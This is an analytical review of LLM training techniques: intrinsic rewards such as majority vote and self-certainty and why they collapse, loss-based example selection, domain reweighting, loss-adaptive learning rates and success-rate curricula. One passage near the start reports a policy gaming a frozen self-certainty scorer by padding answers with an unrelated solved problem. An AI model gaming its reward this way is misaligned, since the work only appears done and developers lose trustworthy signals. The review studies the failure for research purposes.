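| Correct answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Majority vote | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Intuitor scored within about three points of a run trained on correct answers in mathematics, and clearly better on code, which neither run had trained on. Its whole gain on the mathematics benchmark came in the first ten updates, after which it scored 61.8 percent, compared with 59.6 percent for the run trained on correct answers.

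Zhao and colleagues also compared using a frozen copy of the starting model to compute self-certainty with using the current policy. With the frozen scorer, the policy learned at about update 100 to raise its score by adding an unrelated, already solved problem to its answers. Responses suddenly became longer and accuracy collapsed. With the current policy as scorer, training stayed stable, and they concluded that updating the scorer prevents this kind of exploitation.

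Keeping the scorer current does not seem to be enough to prevent failure in longer runs. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested self-certainty and majority votes as rewards on several models and subjects. Every model failed under prolonged training except Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which stayed stable only with the majority vote. Its self-certainty run collapsed after about 200 steps.

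### The sharpening theorem

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, argue that all these rewards sharpen the model, meaning that they amplify the preferences it starts with. For the majority vote, the derivation has four steps:

1. With a KL penalty of weight β and a fixed reward r, the best policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by e^(r/β) and then rescales so that the total is 1.
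2. The reward is 1 for responses with the majority answer and 0 for others, so the multipliers are e^(1/β) and 1.
3. If the majority answer has probability p, the ideal update therefore multiplies its odds, p/(1 − p), by e^(1/β).
4. The updated policy becomes the reference for the next update, and the process repeats.

With β = 1, an answer that starts at 0.60 has odds of 1.5. Multiplying the odds by 2.718 three times raises its probability to 0.80, then 0.92, then 0.97. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct, so if the majority answer is wrong and the right one starts at 0.30, the right answer falls to 0.15, then 0.06, then 0.02.

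The theorem assumes that the majority answer never changes and that its probability rises at every update. Under these assumptions, the probability converges to 1, and the remaining gap is multiplied by e^(−1/β) at each update, or about 0.37 when β is 1.

A steady rise does not guarantee that result. The sequence 0.60, 0.65, 0.675, 0.6875 and so on keeps rising but never passes 0.70. The proof in the appendix makes a stronger assumption, that every update covers at least some fixed share of the distance to the ideal. This guarantees convergence to 1, but the stated rate requires every update to cover the whole distance. If each covers a tenth, the gap eventually shrinks by about 6 percent per update instead of 63 percent. Even ideal updates reach the stated rate only in the limit. In the example, successive updates multiply the gap by 0.49, 0.42 and 0.39, approaching 0.37.

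The fourth step also matters, because with a fixed reference model, the more usual arrangement, the answer in the example would go to 0.80 and stay there. Most of the experiments in the paper have no KL penalty, so β in the theorem does not correspond to any setting in those runs. When He and colleagues added a penalty with β = 0.005, it delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. They suggest that the reward and the penalty conflict and make training oscillate. A simpler reason is that a β of 0.005 multiplies the majority answer's odds by e^200, so the ideal policy is almost certain of that answer even with a fixed reference.

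For the other rewards, the paper only sketches a proof, which assumes that more probable responses earn higher rewards. Average log-probability satisfies this assumption for responses of equal length. The sketch also covers negative entropy, which doesn't always satisfy it, since "mat" and "roof" earn the same entropy reward at the same position although one is seven times as likely. He et al. acknowledge that self-certainty needs a separate analysis. The case for sharpening with negative entropy and self-certainty therefore rests mainly on experiments.

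### Rise and fall

The main experiments trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, about 17,000 mathematics problems, with 64 problems per update and eight rollouts per problem. On three competition benchmarks, majority-vote training at first matched or beat training on correct answers. Later, the majority-vote reward kept rising while accuracy on those benchmarks fell.

He and colleagues then compared five rewards, tuning the settings separately for each. They found three patterns of failure:

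- Majority vote and self-certainty declined gradually, and neither collapsed within one pass through the data.
- Sequence probability made responses too short, as its formula would suggest.
- Negative entropy and average log-probability led the model to repeat itself, because predictable repetition improves an average over tokens.

Some settings strongly affected when training collapsed. With each batch of 64 problems split into 64 separate updates, majority-vote training collapsed within 20 steps, probably in part because the rewards for later updates came from votes by an older policy. More rollouts also brought collapse sooner, although they make each vote more reliable. Training collapsed within 180 steps with 32 rollouts and within 220 with 16, but stayed stable for the whole pass through the data with eight or fewer. Even with the most stable combination of settings, it collapsed at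 around 1,000 steps, or about four passes.

The researchers trained the model separately on each of 25 problems for 100 passes, using average log-probability as the reward. In 22 runs, the model became more confident in the answer it already favored, whether or not it was right. In the other three, its top answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong. The model usually ended up with the right answer if its highest-scoring rollout was right for most of the run. These results fit the sharpening account well, though the runs did not test the majority vote.

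### Why the majority answers change

If the majority answer to each problem never changed, label accuracy could not fall. The theorem alone therefore cannot explain why it fell in the experiments.

The paper tracks reward accuracy, the share of rollouts whose majority-vote reward matches the reward that the true answer would give. Every rollout matches when the majority answer is correct, but when it is wrong, the only rollouts that match are those whose answer is neither the majority answer nor the correct one, and sharpening removes those. If the majority answers stayed fixed, sharpening could lower reward accuracy only to the share of problems with a correct majority. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, reward accuracy fell almost to zero by step 200. Unless that model started with hardly any correct majorities, many of them must have become wrong during training.

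He and colleagues checked the assumption of a fixed majority by training on four problems separately for 50 steps each, and the leading answer never changed. But they used 1,024 rollouts per vote, while the main experiments used eight. If the model gives one answer a probability of 0.60 and its only rival 0.40, the rival wins a vote of eight 29 percent of the time, with ties settled at random. The check also involved only one problem at a time. In a single pass through DAPO-17k, each problem appears only once, so any change in the model's answer before then comes from training on other problems.

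Training can also improve the majority answers. The same paper compares two Qwen2.5-Math models after TTRL with the majority vote of 1,024 samples from each model before training. Single answers from the trained models averaged 48.9 percent accuracy for the smaller model and 68.1 percent for the larger one, while the untrained majority votes scored 37.3 and 50.8 percent. If training had only made each model certain of its original majority answers, it could hardly have beaten those votes. The paper gives the benchmark as AIME 2024, but the trained models' scores appear to be those that *TTRL* reports for AMC, an easier competition. The comparison between votes and trained models holds either way.

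*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) proposes that the harmful changes arise because all problems share the same weights. Suppose the model favours "yes" on half of the problems and "no" on the other half, each with a probability of 0.62, and chance shifts all of them slightly towards "yes". The probability of the preferred answer is now 0.65 in the first half and 0.60 in the second. With three samples per vote, the average push towards a preferred answer with probability p is p(1 − p)(2p − 1), which is 0.067 for the first half and 0.047 for the second. The net push is towards "yes", so the shift grows. If all the problems had started at 0.88, the same shift would produce a push of 0.076 towards "yes" and 0.084 towards "no", so the shift would shrink. The crossover is at a starting probability of about 0.79.

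Adding problems makes this worse. Each problem's own weights get a smaller share of the training, so its answer takes longer to settle, while every problem contributes to the updates of the shared weights. In one set of simulations, the threshold was about 536 problems. Training on many more than that raised the reward almost to 1 while accuracy fell from 80 to 50 percent, because every problem ended with the same answer. The threshold depends on how strongly the problems are linked.

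Ding then trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models, to compare sums of digits. A version designed to cancel any shift common to all inputs never collapsed, but adding a shared bias brought the collapse back, which is good evidence for the mechanism in that network. Predictions from measurements taken before training matched the outcome in 71 percent of cases, no better than predicting collapse every time. The study did not test a pretrained language model. In the simulations, larger groups of samples raised the threshold, so the model does not readily explain why collapse came sooner with 16 or 32 rollouts.

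Wrong majority votes cause much of the damage, whatever makes the majorities change. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) used true answers to identify wrong votes and reduced their effect on training almost to nothing. For most models, the result was comparable to training on the true answers. But identifying wrong votes this way requires the labels that the method is meant to avoid. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning with Majority Voting* (2026) instead tracks how dominant the leading answer is and how often it has changed in recent steps. These measures need no labels, but they can't distinguish a stable right answer from a stable wrong one.

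### Small datasets and test-time training

Intrinsic rewards are safer on small datasets. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on between 32 and 16,384 problems, with 600 updates of 32 problems in every run. Runs with up to 128 problems stayed stable, while those with 512 or more collapsed. With 32 problems, the majority vote soon became almost unanimous and accuracy stayed high. The contrast between 32 and 512 problems held across three random seeds.

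The researchers suggest that training on a few problems changes the model only locally. With 32 problems, its KL divergence from the starting model reached 0.057 after 600 updates, about half the divergence with 512 problems. Another likely reason is that unanimous groups produce no update in GRPO. In the 32-problem run, the model saw every problem at every update, so the votes quickly became unanimous and learning nearly stopped. In the 16,384-problem run, it saw each problem about once, and most batches would still have contained split votes.

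Test-time training, which trains a model on the problems it has to answer, usually involves few problems. On the 40 problems of AMC23, majority-vote training improved accuracy, which then levelled off without collapsing. Accuracy also rose on AIME24, which was not used in training.

Sharpening can help on some problems while making the model surer of wrong answers to others. The researchers picked 32 problems where the most common of 64 sampled answers was wrong and had more than 40 percent of the votes. After 100 steps, every label was wrong, yet accuracy on AIME24 and AMC23 had improved. In a smaller test, they trained one at a time on six problems whose highest-scoring answers were mostly wrong, and the model's answers to two other problems went from wrong to right. The model had also corrected those two in the earlier single-problem runs, so they were not a random choice.

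One possible explanation is that sharpening helps wherever the model's preferred answer is already right, even if the training problems are different. Another is that the model learns to finish its answers in the required format. The 32-problem test had no run with a format reward for comparison, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

Training can fail even on a small dataset. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME25, another small set of competition problems. Almost all the labels were wrong from the start. Agreement rose until nearly every rollout gave the same answer, and accuracy fell to zero. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the majority answer is wrong far more often on harder problems, so test-time training is riskiest on the problems where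 a model most needs to improve.

### Collapse with an outside checker

Accuracy can also rise and then fall when the reward comes from outside the model, so this pattern alone does not point to an intrinsic reward. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained 3B and 7B Qwen2.5 models to write programs, with a reward of 1 or 0 from an outside checker that ran the code. In a 200-step run of the 7B model, the share of correct programs rose from 25 to 81 percent within 50 steps, then fell to near zero by the end. A KL penalty did not prevent the fall. In 50-step runs, the success rate peaked at 100 percent and ended at 6 percent without the penalty and 7 percent with it. A single run of Gemma-3-4B peaked at 32.8 percent and ended at zero.

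The readings behind these figures are very noisy. Lin restarted training from the checkpoint at step 50, near the peak, and from the one at step 150, after the fall. Over the next twenty steps, the success rates averaged 27 and 24 percent, but the readings at the final step were 81 percent and zero. Choosing the highest of many noisy readings as the peak also exaggerates any later fall. The study reports an average drop of about 17 points from peak to end in 20-step runs of the 7B model, both with GRPO and with a simpler algorithm, and some of that drop would appear even if underlying performance had not declined.

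If the collapse is real, a developer using an outside checker can see it, because the reward falls along with the success rate, and can return to an earlier checkpoint. When the reward comes from a majority vote, it keeps rising, and the developer can detect the damage only by testing on labelled problems. The two kinds of collapse may also have different causes. He et al. compared the two rewards in the same setup and report collapse only with the majority vote, so the choice of reward explains at least part of the failure there.

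They also tested a reward that lies between the two. The model wrote arithmetic expressions to reach a target number and then, under a separate prompt, judged whether each expression was correct. Checking an expression is much easier than finding one. This reward worked better than average log-probability. The accuracy of the judgments dropped at around step 200 but recovered. The paper classes the reward as external, but the model still supplies the judgments, and the results depended on how well it could judge. The 1.7B base model succeeded with only one of two judging prompts, while the instruction-tuned version succeeded with both.

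### Collapse as a measurement, and larger models

He et al. propose using the timing of collapse to choose which models to train. Their Model Collapse Step is the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1 percent during majority-vote training. Across seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, those that collapsed later tended to gain more from ordinary training on correct answers. With settings chosen to speed up the collapse, testing all seven models took 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for the full training runs the test would replace.

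The steps were 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195, so the models fall into an early group of three and a late group of four. The correlation may mostly reflect the difference between these groups, which would make the test better for ruling out weak candidates than for ranking strong ones. The test's formula for reward accuracy compares each reward with the one the correct answer would give, although the paper states that the test needs no correct answers. A version without them would need another way to detect collapse.

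The models in these collapse experiments have between 1 and 8 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues report gains from self-certainty in models of up to 14 billion, but gains in a short run do not show that a longer run would stay stable. He and colleagues compared model sizes twice, and the larger model collapsed first both times. Qwen3-4B collapsed before Qwen3-1.7B, and the 8-billion-parameter OctoThinker collapsed about 40 steps before the 3-billion-parameter one. He and colleagues suggest that larger models are more sensitive to wrong labels.

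Two pairs are too few to establish a trend, and other differences between models mattered at least as much as size. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model already fine-tuned on worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1 kept its reward accuracy above 80 percent throughout training, while that of Qwen2.5-1.5B fell almost to zero. The sharpening calculation applies to a model of any size because it uses only the answers' probabilities. But the step counts and dataset thresholds come from a few small models trained mostly on mathematics, and could be quite different for a much larger model. A stronger model's majority answer should be correct more often on the same problems, but developers would probably train it on harder ones, where the majority answer is more often wrong.

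## Choosing examples and learning rates by the model's loss

A model can raise an intrinsic reward by changing what it writes, but it can't lower its loss on a training example that way, because somebody else wrote the text. Training programs use this loss to choose examples, weight whole domains of text and set the learning rate. But the loss still changes with every update, and a high loss can have several causes. *DomainPilot* (2026), a method for mixing fine-tuning data, lists new material, noise, a difficult domain and unstable measurements on short texts.

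### Training on high-loss examples

The simplest rule is to measure the loss on every example, train on those with the highest loss, and repeat. Training on an example involves computing its loss, so updating the losses takes extra computation only for the examples that weren't chosen. A program that skips this update has to rely on their old losses.

Here are four examples over two rounds, with invented numbers. Each round trains the model on the two examples with the highest stored losses and then stores their new losses. B and C are similar problems, and D has the wrong label.

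| Example | Loss at the start | Stored after round 1 | Actual after round 1 | Stored after round 2 | Actual after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, easy | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| B, hard | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| C, similar to B | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| D, mislabelled | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Average | 1.53 | 1.28 | 1.20 | 1.05 | 1.20 |

Round 1 trains on B and D. What the model learns from B also helps with C, but C's stored loss stays at 1.2, so round 2 trains on C and D although B's actual loss is now higher than C's. The model also gets worse at A, but A's stored loss stays at 0.4, so round 3 will pick B and D again. D takes up half of the training in every round because its loss never falls. A real network may eventually memorize D's wrong label, which does a different kind of harm. Between the two rounds, the average stored loss falls from 1.28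 to 1.05, while the actual average stays the same.

*Online Batch Selection for Faster Training of Neural Networks* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2015) tested an early version of this rule on image classifiers. The rule sorts all N training examples by their latest known loss and picks the one at rank i with probability proportional to s^(−i/N). The selection pressure s is roughly how many times likelier the top example is to be picked than the bottom one. An example halfway down the ranking is a tenth as likely to be picked as the top one when s = 100, and one ten-thousandth as likely when s = 10⁸.

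On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a pressure of 100 clearly sped up training. Training was faster still at 10⁸ for the first ten passes through the data, but then the loss stopped falling and training sometimes diverged. Loshchilov and Hutter then recomputed every example's loss once every two passes, which brought the total overhead to about 20 percent. Recomputing made little difference at a pressure of 100 but helped greatly at 10⁸, so stale losses did more harm when selection relied on them more strongly.

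With recomputation, training was about five times as fast as usual, or three times as fast after the researchers tuned both methods' settings. Preliminary tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, showed no benefit over ordinary shuffling.

### A bonus for neglected examples

Even with a correct score, an example like A can rank too low to be picked for a long time. Gan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sample Hardness*, add a bonus for neglect. They call it staleness compensation, but it counts the rounds since the program last selected an example, whereas staleness in the usual sense concerns how outdated the stored score is. The bonus multiplies an example's score by

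1 + λ(1 − e^(−ν/τ)),

where ν is the number of rounds since the last selection, λ is the largest possible bonus and τ sets how fast the bonus grows. If λ is 0.5 and τ is 5, the multiplier is 1.09 after one round and 1.43 after ten. An example with a score of 0.40 that has waited ten rounds then reaches 0.57 and overtakes one with a score of 0.50 from the last round, which gets 0.55.

The score combines an example's smoothed loss, its recent fall in loss and its recent rise. A small network adjusts the three weights and receives a reward when the loss over the full dataset goes down.

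On Tiny-ImageNet, another set of photographs, training on half of the examples in each round gave 49.1 percent accuracy with the bonus and 48.1 percent without it. With 30 or 70 percent of the examples, the bonus added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. The loss signals matter more than the bonus, since choosing half of the examples at random in each round gave 42.8 percent. Training on all of the examples gave 45.0 percent.

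Gan and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on mathematics, using half the examples in each round and the same number of steps as a run on all the data. The model matched or beat the full run on five benchmarks. Accuracy on AMC23 rose from 82.5 to 85.0 percent, which is one problem out of 40. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, it rose from 60.1 to 62.6 percent. They did not include a run on random halves, so it is unclear how much the choice of examples contributed.

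The reported overhead also seems low for the method as described. The method measures the loss on the full dataset after every round, which should take up to a third as long as training on it. But for ImageNet, Gan and colleagues report a total overhead of 0.114 hours, compared with 17.5 hours for full training. I suspect the program measures many of the losses less often than the description implies, in which case some scores would be stale in the usual sense too.

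### Reducible loss

Fresh scores and bonuses don't solve the problem with D, which is mislabelled. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022) handle mislabelled examples in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable* by subtracting the loss of a separate model trained on held-out data. Nothing in the held-out data helps to predict a wrong label, so D has a high loss under both models and the difference is small. If the separate model's losses on A, B, C and D are 0.3, 0.5, 0.4 and 2.4, the starting scores are 0.1, 1.5, 0.8 and 0.1, and the program picks B and C.

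The method, RHO-LOSS, follows from a short derivation:

1. The aim is to find the example that would most raise the log-probability of the held-out answers if the model trained on it.
2. By Bayes' rule, this gain equals the current model's loss on the example minus the loss it would have if it had also learned the held-out data.
3. Keeping a second model up to date for this would be expensive. RHO-LOSS replaces it with a model trained on the held-out data alone, and computes that model's losses once, before the main training starts.

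The separate model's loss is fixed, so the score changes only when the current model's loss does. In most of the tests, each step draws 320 examples, measures the current model's loss on all of them, and trains on the 32 with the highest scores.

| Final accuracy | Highest loss | Ordinary shuffling | RHO-LOSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 87% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10, 10% of labels corrupted | 28% | 85% | 91% |
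| CIFAR-100 | 42% | 54% | 61% |
| CIFAR-100, 10% of labels corrupted | 4% | 50% | 60% |

Corrupting a tenth of the labels was enough to ruin selection by high loss, while RHO-LOSS hardly suffered.

Mindermann and colleagues got higher accuracy by freezing the second model, although the derivation calls for one that keeps learning. With 20 percent of CIFAR-10's labels corrupted, accuracy was 88.6 percent with the frozen model and 86.1 percent with the updated one. On clean data, training with the updated model was faster at first but reached a lower final accuracy.

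They give two reasons. First, when both models train on a bad example, both losses fall, so the difference stays large and the program picks the example again. Second, the chosen examples suit the main model, so the second model gets worse at everything else. Zhao and colleagues found the opposite when they used self-certainty as a reward. Their policy exploited a frozen scorer, while an updated one was stable. The results probably differ because their policy wrote the text being scored, whereas a classifier cannot change its training labels.

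*No Train No Gain* (2023), a study of efficient training methods, lists three sources of extra computation: training the separate model, running it once over the training set, and measuring current losses to choose each batch. The last recurs at every step, and measuring ten examples for each one used takes about 3.3 times as much computation as the training step itself, although spare machines can share the work. On Clothing-1M, a set of a million web images with many wrong labels, RHO-LOSS needed on average 18 times fewer steps than shuffling. When Mindermann and colleagues counted all the computation for one network, RHO-LOSS used 2.7 times less than shuffling.

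### Perplexity filters and frozen scorers

A perplexity filter scores each text once, before training. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) describes the common form, in which a language model computes the perplexity of every text and the filter removes the outliers. *SynthCoder* (2025), a system for code completion, discards the 5 percent of examples with the lowest perplexity and the 5 percent with the highest. The reasoning is that the model has already learned the easiest examples and the hardest contain more errors.

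SynthCoder scores the examples with the base model it is about to train, and builds a separate dataset for each model family. The scores still describe that model as it was before its first update. An example just above the lower cut-off may be fully learned after a hundred updates, but it stays in the dataset. The upper cut-off has the same problem as the simple loss rule, because high perplexity alone cannot distinguish a hard, useful example like B from a mistake like D.

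Other filters use models that have no part in the training. *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025) describes a method that takes a set of existing models and checks, for each domain of text, whether the models with higher perplexity on that domain also make more errors on a benchmark. It then draws pretraining text from the domains where this correlation is strongest. Training the new model doesn't change those perplexities, so there is no feedback loop, and many runs can share the scores. But the scores also don't reflect what the new model has learned during training.

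A fixed filter can suit one model and not another. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models of up to a billion parameters on a 670-million-token sample of web text and on five filtered versions of it. With little computation, the unfiltered text gave the worst results. With enough passes through the data, models of 330 million parameters or more did best when trained on the unfiltered text. Even documents with their words in random order eventually helped.

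The five filters used rules and classifiers, so the result does not directly apply to filtering by perplexity. But it suggests that a threshold tuned on a small model may throw away text that a larger one could use. Mohri and colleagues also note that false text written in the style of good text could still do harm.

### When selection matters

A program can also score examples during only part of the run, rather than once or at every step. In *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) estimated how much the final model would change if a given example were missing from a given step. They trained Pythia-410M, a small language model, on 1 percent of the Pile, a large text collection. Examples had a strong influence in a brief phase at the start, much less in a long middle phase, and gradually more towards the end. Early updates are large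 and affect all later ones. In the middle phase, later, similar examples replace much of what an example contributed.

They then selected data only in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000. This gave 96 percent of the improvement from selecting throughout. Selecting only in the first 2,000 steps, less than 4 percent of the run, gave about half of that improvement.

The reported cut in overhead, more than fivefold, is harder to follow. If the opening phase is the first 2,000 steps, the run has more than 50,000 steps, so selection after step 20,000 would cover over half of it. The program also chose examples by how closely their gradients matched those of validation data, so loss-based selection could behave differently. A program that paused loss-based selection would have to measure the losses again before resuming, because the stored ones would be thousands of updates old.

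### Mixing domains by their current loss

Pretraining data comes from domains such as web pages, code and mathematics, and the model's loss on each domain can be used to set that domain's weight in training. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (Yuan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes DoReMi, a 2023 method that works much like RHO-LOSS but on whole domains. It subtracts a reference model's loss from the current loss of a small proxy model and raises the weight of domains where this excess is large. If two domains have equal weights and excess losses of 0.4 and 0.1, multiplying each weight by e raised to its excess and then rescaling gives 0.57 and 0.43. As the proxy's loss on a domain approaches the reference model's, the excess shrinks and the domain's weight falls.

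In pretraining, the model usually sees each text only once, so the loss on a batch depends heavily on which texts it contains. Yuan and colleagues found that this made DoReMi's weights swing widely, which DoReMi handles by averaging them over the whole run. Yuan and colleagues' method instead feeds the current domain losses into a small network that outputs a probability distribution over mixtures, and trains that network to lower the loss on validation data. The weights settled quickly, and the resulting model matched the average accuracy of RegMix, a method that fits a curve to many small runs, with 0.8 percent of the training compute.

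*Beyond Data Schedule* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reverses the rule by giving less weight to domains with a high loss. Its method, LARE, leaves the mixture of texts unchanged and multiplies each domain's loss by a weight proportional to 1/√(running loss), scaled so that the average weight is 1. In a simplified model, the random noise in the gradient grows with the square root of the loss, and the weights cancel that growth.

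In a mixture with seven parts general knowledge to one part mathematics, losses of 2.65 and 0.50 give weights of 0.86 and 1.98, so mathematics counts 2.3 times as much per token. This weighting reinforces itself, because the extra weight lowers the loss on mathematics, which raises its weight again. The effect is mild because the weights are inversely proportional to the square root of the loss, so halving a domain's loss raises its relative weight by only 41 percent. In a run with this mixture, the ratio of the two weights averaged 2.30 after the warm-up and ended at 2.41.

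| Weight of mathematics relative to knowledge | MMLU (general knowledge) | GSM8K (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, fixed | 31.4% | 27.7% |
| 2, fixed | 32.3% | 38.6% |
| Set by LARE | 32.2% | 39.8% |

Most of the gain comes from giving mathematics more weight, and a fixed ratio of 2 does almost as well. The feedback removes the need to search for that ratio. In a longer run on 240 billion tokens that included code, LARE raised the average over five benchmarks by 7.84 points, with most of the improvement in mathematics and code. Each figure comes from a single run.

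Developers can also choose a data mixture without using the model's current loss. For Olmo 3, a family of open models, *Olmix* (2026) trained many small, separate runs on different mixtures and fitted a regression that predicts performance from the mixture weights. When the available data changes, it keeps the proportions among the unaffected domains and recomputes the rest. This avoids feedback within a run, but small runs can also mislead. Yuan and colleagues found that the ranking of some domains reversed when they used ten times as much data.

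### Setting the learning rate from the loss

Fine-tuning on new material often makes a model worse at things it could do before, which researchers call forgetting. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, argue that the risk is greatest while the loss is high:

1. For a small learning rate η, one update changes the log-probability of an old answer by at most roughly a constant times η times the size of the gradient.
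2. The gradient depends on the gap between the model's probabilities and the target's. That gap is at most a constant times the square root of the loss.
3. Forgetting per update is therefore at most about a constant times η√loss, and making η proportional to 1/√loss keeps this limit the same throughout.

The FINCH schedule divides a base learning rate by the square root of a running average of the loss, up to a cap. When that average is 4, the learning rate is half the base rate, and when it is 0.25, twice the base rate. FINCH therefore raises the rate as the loss falls, whereas PyTorch's plateau rule lowers it late in training. If the larger steps push the loss back up, the rate drops again.

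The tests covered two models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3-8B, and three subjects: facts about invented authors, instructions in Galician, and chemistry. These are the results for Qwen3-4B on the invented authors, with changes in points relative to the original model:

| Training | Accuracy on new facts | Four general benchmarks | TruthfulQA accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 83.5% | −9.6 | −13.9 | +14.7 |
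| STM, which ignores the hardest tokens | 53.8% | +0.6 | −0.7 | +1.9 |
| FINCH | 83.3% | +0.1 | −2.6 | +9.1 |

STM forgot little because it improved little on the original model, which already scored 53.5 percent. Standard fine-tuning with a small learning rate also fell short, at 65.8 percent. Across all six combinations of model and subject, the average drops on the general benchmarks added up to 61.9 points with standard fine-tuning and 3.9 with FINCH, a reduction of 93 percent. Gains offset drops in that sum, which makes the result look slightly better than it is. For example, the average change of −1.2 points for Llama on the invented authors includes a fall of 4.2 points on one benchmark.

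The experiments support FINCH better than the theory does. The proof assumes plain gradient steps, but Prashant and colleagues trained with AdamW. AdamW rescales its steps, so a higher loss doesn't necessarily produce a larger update. The main comparisons used schedules that warm up and then decay, which leaves open whether a preset schedule that starts low and keeps rising would do as well without measuring the loss.

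Calibration still got worse. With FINCH, accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by only 2.6 points, while the Brier score, which is calculated using the model's stated confidence in its answers, rose by 9.1. Most of the damage was therefore probably to the stated confidence.

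## Measuring problem difficulty by the model's success rate

In group-based reinforcement learning, the model learns nothing from the hardest problems, whereas a high-loss example provides a text to learn from however hard it is. When the rollouts in a group are all wrong or all right, every reward equals the group average, so GRPO's advantages are all zero. Many programs therefore estimate how often the model solves each problem and favour those with intermediate success rates. Training on these problems raises their success rates out of that range.

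### Why the middle gives the most signal

If an answer is right with probability p, its reward has a variance of p(1 − p). This equals 1/4 − (p − 1/2)², so it peaks at 0.25 when p is one half. At p = 0.95 it is 0.0475.

If the model's success rate on a problem is p, a group of eight answers contains both right and wrong ones with probability 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. This probability is 0.992 at p = 0.5 but 0.337 at p = 0.95, where about two groups in three produce no update.

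*ThinkPrior* (Sha, Zhai and Zhao, 2026) shows that when GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the squared advantages in a group of eight answers add up to 7 whenever the group contains both right and wrong answers. With one right answer, its advantage is 2.47 and each of the others gets −0.35. With four right, the advantages are 0.94 and −0.94. Difficulty therefore affects how often a problem gives a signal, but not the signal's total size. Without the division, the expected sum is 7p(1 − p), where p is the model's success rate. Moving from p = 0.5 to 0.95 then cuts the expected sum by a factor of 5.3, compared with 2.9 when GRPO does divide.

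In runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 38 percent of groups of rollouts in the first ten steps had equal rewards when problems were picked at random. DAPO discards such groups and samples more until the batch is full, so it generated 8,256 rollouts to use 3,840. ThinkPrior starts from a smaller model's success rates and updates them during training. Adding it to DAPO cut the total to 7,381 with the same accuracy, but the smaller model first had to write 4,000 answers, so the saving depends on reusing those answers across runs.

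None of these quantities measures what the model learns. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) also aims for a success rate of one half, but describes this as a target for the signal and "not a global curriculum". Its method changes a problem's difficulty instead of choosing a different problem. New rollouts continue from the opening of a successful answer if the problem is hard, and from the opening of a failed answer if it is easy.

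### A medium band with changing members

In *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K and measured its success rate on 1,495 of the training problems by sampling 32 answers to each at 14 points in the run. Success rates rose on average, but the problems largely kept their order of difficulty. The rank correlation between the initial and later success rates was 0.93 after 100 steps and 0.81 at the end.

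The medium band, with success rates from 0.375 to 0.625, started with 270 problems. Only 56 of them, or 20.74 percent, were in the band at the end, along with 104 problems that were not in it at the start. The band's membership can change this much even if the problems stay in the same order of difficulty. For example, if the success rates of three problems rise from 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 to 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, their order is unchanged but none of them is still in the band.

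Chance explains part of the turnover. If true success rates were spread evenly, about a third of the band's problems would fall outside it when an unchanged model was measured a second time. After 100 steps, 41 percent had left, so much of the early turnover could be noise. Noise alone cannot explain the 79 percent that had left by the end.

Noise also weakens the finding that difficulty often changes direction. With a threshold of 0.125 for counting a change in success rate, 53 percent of problems reversed direction at least once, but with a threshold of 0.25, only 5 percent did. For a problem with a success rate near one half, the difference between two estimates based on 32 answers each has a standard error of 0.125, equal to the lower threshold.

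Li and colleagues then compared four ways of training:

- Standard training used every problem without selection.
- The static curriculum went from the easiest problem to the hardest, using success rates measured once before training.
- Fixed-medium training sampled eight fresh answers and used a problem only if three to five were right.
- The staged curriculum also used fresh answers, but moved through five overlapping bands, from five to seven right answers down to one to three.

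| Accuracy on the GSM8K test | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 64.59% | 64.14% | 64.59% | 64.44% |
| Static | 65.35% | 64.97% | 65.35% | 65.22% |
| Fixed-medium | 64.59% | 64.22% | 64.67% | 64.49% |
| Staged, fourth band (two to four right) | 65.58% | 65.35% | 66.79% | 65.91% |
| Staged, after 100 updates in the fifth band | 63.53% | 64.04% | 64.58% | 64.05% |

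The static curriculum beat fixed-medium training in all three runs, even though its scores were out of date and fixed-medium training used fresh ones. The staged curriculum did better still, but in two runs it led the static one by only three and five problems out of 1,319.

That lead may be understated. For the first three rows, Li and colleagues report the best test score at any point in the run, which favours those methods. They chose the staged checkpoint without using the test set, and the staged curriculum had 640 fewer training problems.

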